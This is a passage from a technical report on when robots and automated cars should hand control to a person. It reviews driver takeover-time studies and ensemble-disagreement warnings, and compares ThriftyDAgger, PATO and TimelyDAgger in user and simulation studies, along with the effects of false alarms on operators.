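| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Request by sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

(The second and third rows rest on five or fewer studies.)

A gate designed for the average driver would call many people too late. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a bell curve, about 2% of these drivers would need more than eight seconds. The real share is probably higher, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses.

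A driver may also start to move the wheel before being ready to take over. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, notes that looking at the road, understanding it and being able to control the car develop at different rates. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers in a simulator decided how to respond to a car's suggestions. When they had more than 3.5 seconds to respond, the drivers' choices came close to the best ones by their own ratings of safety and time saved. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices whatever the car suggested.

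*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and finds recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten studies that allowed a comparison, the recommended warning time averaged 8.65 seconds, six seconds longer than the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In eight of those studies, however, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the six-second margin partly reflects which times the researchers chose to test.

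Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) found similar results on real roads in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*. All their participants switched off the automation within ten seconds of the request. The timing and order of their actions varied, and depended more on where they were looking when the request came than on how many requests they had already had.

### Is an ensemble's warning long enough?

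In Grewal and colleagues' simulated drives in milder weather, the ensemble of five predicted every failure one second ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead. With one second of warning, the average driver in the meta-analysis would not have touched the controls before the car left the road, and with three seconds they would have begun to act only about 0.3 seconds before it left. Grewal and colleagues didn't test longer warnings.

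If the car starts to brake automatically as soon as the ensemble members disagree, the driver can have some extra time to take over, provided that slowing down is safe. A robot arm can often stay still until the person is ready, unless it is holding a pan over a flame or something around it is moving.

### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots threading rings over pegs. Between calls, the participants played a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. When a chime sounded, they switched screens and used the keyboard to control the robot that needed help. If several robots needed help, the robots waited in a queue.

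Everyone tried four methods in random order, for 350 timesteps each. With HG-DAgger there was no game, and the participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in. These are the averages:

| Method | Handoffs | Human steps | Tasks completed | Pairs found | Steps each robot waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
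| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | – |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger was best on every measure. Compared with the next best methods, the robots completed 80% more tasks and the participants found 58% more pairs. Even with ThriftyDAgger, the participants were controlling a robot in about half of the timesteps, so three robots of this quality took up about half of one person's working time.

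After trying all four methods, participants rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5. Both ratings were lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, they felt that the robots kept sending requests for help in very similar states.

The recorded times help explain the game scores. Subtracting the time spent controlling robots from the length of each session leaves 165 seconds for the game with SafeDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 260 with ThriftyDAgger. Participants found about 6.4, 6.5 and 7.6 pairs per minute of that time, respectively. More than half of ThriftyDAgger's lead over LazyDAgger therefore came from giving people more time to play. SafeDAgger interrupted people twice as often as LazyDAgger, yet people found pairs at nearly the same rate with both.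 The interruptions were annoying, but there is no sign here that they hurt people's play other than by taking up time.

The study had only ten participants, and each session lasted only 10 to 13 minutes. SafeDAgger used a recommended threshold that marks about 20% of states as unsafe, and a less sensitive setting might have interrupted people less.

Two other limits matter more for ensemble gates. First, Hoque and colleagues tested ensemble disagreement as the sole trigger only outside the user study, so we don't know how it would have affected participants' workload or game scores. Second, whenever a person had control, the simulation paused until they pressed a key, so a participant could take five seconds to understand the scene without the ring moving. The study measured how much of people's time the calls took, but not whether the calls came early enough.

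### When the call never comes

People can also lose trust in a robot because it does not ask for help. *PATO* (Dass, Pertsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for collecting demonstrations in which one network proposes the next subgoal and an ensemble of policies carries it out. The robot requests help if the ensemble members disagree about the action or if several sampled subgoals differ widely.

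Sixteen students used it to control a physical arm in a toy kitchen. They could see either the robot's video or a series of small puzzles, but not both at once. Dass and colleagues compared the system with unassisted control and with a version of ThriftyDAgger that used the same kind of policy:

| Method | Seconds per demonstration | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 109.5 | 0.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 105.9 | 13.1 |
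| PATO | 85.0 | 15.9 |

The participants trusted PATO more than ThriftyDAgger and reported a lower mental workload, mainly because PATO asked for their input in 82% of cases where the task could continue in more than one way, such as when a bowl could go on a plate or in the oven. ThriftyDAgger rarely asked in these cases. It picked an option at random and was wrong 48% of the time, and the participant then had to undo the mistake.

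This is good evidence that a well-timed question is worth the interruption, but most of the benefit comes from the subgoals. At a fork, the robot is in a familiar situation but needs to know what the person wants. The disagreement among PATO's policies isn't meant to detect that need. In a second study, ten people supervised four simulated arms at once, and removing both triggers raised the average length of a demonstration from 322 to 375 steps. Dass and colleagues didn't test removing each trigger separately.

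Failing to call the person is more serious in a car, where the driver may not know that anything is wrong. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a simulator study with 48 drivers in which the car overlooked hazards and issued no takeover request. They tested displays that put boxes around everything the car had detected, so that a driver could notice a pedestrian without a box. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while showing the car's planned path increased trust more. An ensemble whose members share a mistake also fails without raising an alarm, and a display like this gives the person a chance to notice.

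### When a correction teaches the most

The timing of a call also determines what the robot learns from it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, studied this for large robot models, with an expert who keeps control until the end of the run. Suppose a run takes 100 steps, the robot can do everything except a grasp at steps 51 to 60, and the expert has time for 1,000 steps in total:

- If the expert takes over at the start, the robot gets 10 demonstrations of the grasp, and 90 of the 100 steps in each show what it could already do.
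- If the expert takes over after step 50, the robot gets 20 demonstrations of the grasp for the same effort.
- If the expert takes over after step 60, the robot gets up to 25 demonstrations, but none shows a normal grasp. The expert may also have to undo a failed one first.

To test whether the timing of a takeover matters, Zhao and colleagues had an expert take over at one of six fixed moments in a simulated drawer task with an unfamiliar grasp. They kept the number of expert steps and the training the same. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of runs when the expert had taken over immediately and in 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80. This is the cleanest evidence in this section that timing matters, because nothing else was supposed to differ.

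TimelyDAgger tries to detect automatically when the robot should call the expert. It uses the features that the vision-language part of the model passes to the part that generates actions, and learns from successful demonstrations the main directions in which these features vary. A score measures how much of a new observation's features lies outside those directions, and the robot calls the expert when the score exceeds a threshold.

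The expert's first few actions then show whether the call came at a good time:

1. If the expert starts by reversing the robot's last movement, the call was probably too late, and the threshold goes down.
2. If there is no such reversal and the policy would have done nearly the same as the expert, the call was probably too early, and the threshold goes up.
3. Otherwise the threshold stays where it is.

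A late call multiplies the threshold by $e^{-\beta}$ and an early call multiplies it by $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the step size. With $\beta = 0.1$, a late call lowers a threshold of 1.00 to about 0.90, and an early call then brings it back to 1.00. Because the threshold changes only after a takeover, it will not come down again if it rises so high that the robot stops calling.

Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of collecting expert data in 15 combinations of task and robot model, again with equal numbers of expert steps. Averaging their results gives:

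| How the expert data was collected | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | 49% |
| Takeover triggered by a failure | 47% |
| Diff-DAgger | 52% |
| TimelyDAgger | 70% |

TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. But in what appears to be the drawer task from the fixed-timing test, its policy reached 66%, 12 points below the policy trained on takeovers at step 80.

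The second row stands for human-gated DAgger, but no human was involved. A program took over only after a failure was detected, so these takeovers were late by design, and an attentive person might do much better. Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a physical robot that had to plug in a cable. The method did best there too, but the results come from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they selected the sequences.

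None of the baselines for detecting failures or collecting data used an ensemble of policies, so we can't say whether ensemble disagreement would have triggered a call to the expert earlier or later than TimelyDAgger did. The threshold rule needs only the policy's actions and the expert's, so it would be easy to try with an ensemble.

In the simulations, the expert took over without delay, but a human expert would need time to respond. If a robot runs at 20 steps a second and a person needs 2.7 seconds, the robot must call at about step 26 for the person to take over at step 80. At step 26, the robot may still be doing well, and its score may be low.

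### What repeated false alarms do to people

A gate's detection rate counts a real alarm as a success even if nobody responds to it. In the example at the start of the report, a gate raised 26 alarms, of which eight were real. If the person on call gets used to false alarms and ignores three in ten alarms, whether real or false, they will respond to only 5.6 of the eight real ones on average. The gate's detection rate would still be 80% when measured on a recording, because that measurement doesn't include the person's response.

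Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may mistake a correct but very early takeover request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they decide not to respond. This limits how much a designer can gain by lowering the threshold to get earlier warnings.

SafeDAgger's result in the memory-game study is the closest measurement here of how too many calls affect the people who help robots. SafeDAgger made participants more frustrated, but the study couldn't show whether they would have begun to ignore the chime, because they were told to respond at once. Hoque and colleagues also didn't count how many calls were unnecessary.

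Short experiments may be misleading. In the driving studies, people took control a full second faster the second time because they had learned what to do. Distrust may take much longer to develop, so people who respond faster over a ten-minute session could still be ignoring half the alarms after a month.

Neither Hoque and colleagues nor Dass and colleagues varied the false-alarm rate of an ensemble trigger, and the driving studies described here didn't use ensembles to decide when to call the driver. A direct test would keep the robots and the ensemble the same, give each group of operators a different threshold, and run for weeks. The most useful measurements would be how quickly people respond to real alarms and how many they ignore.
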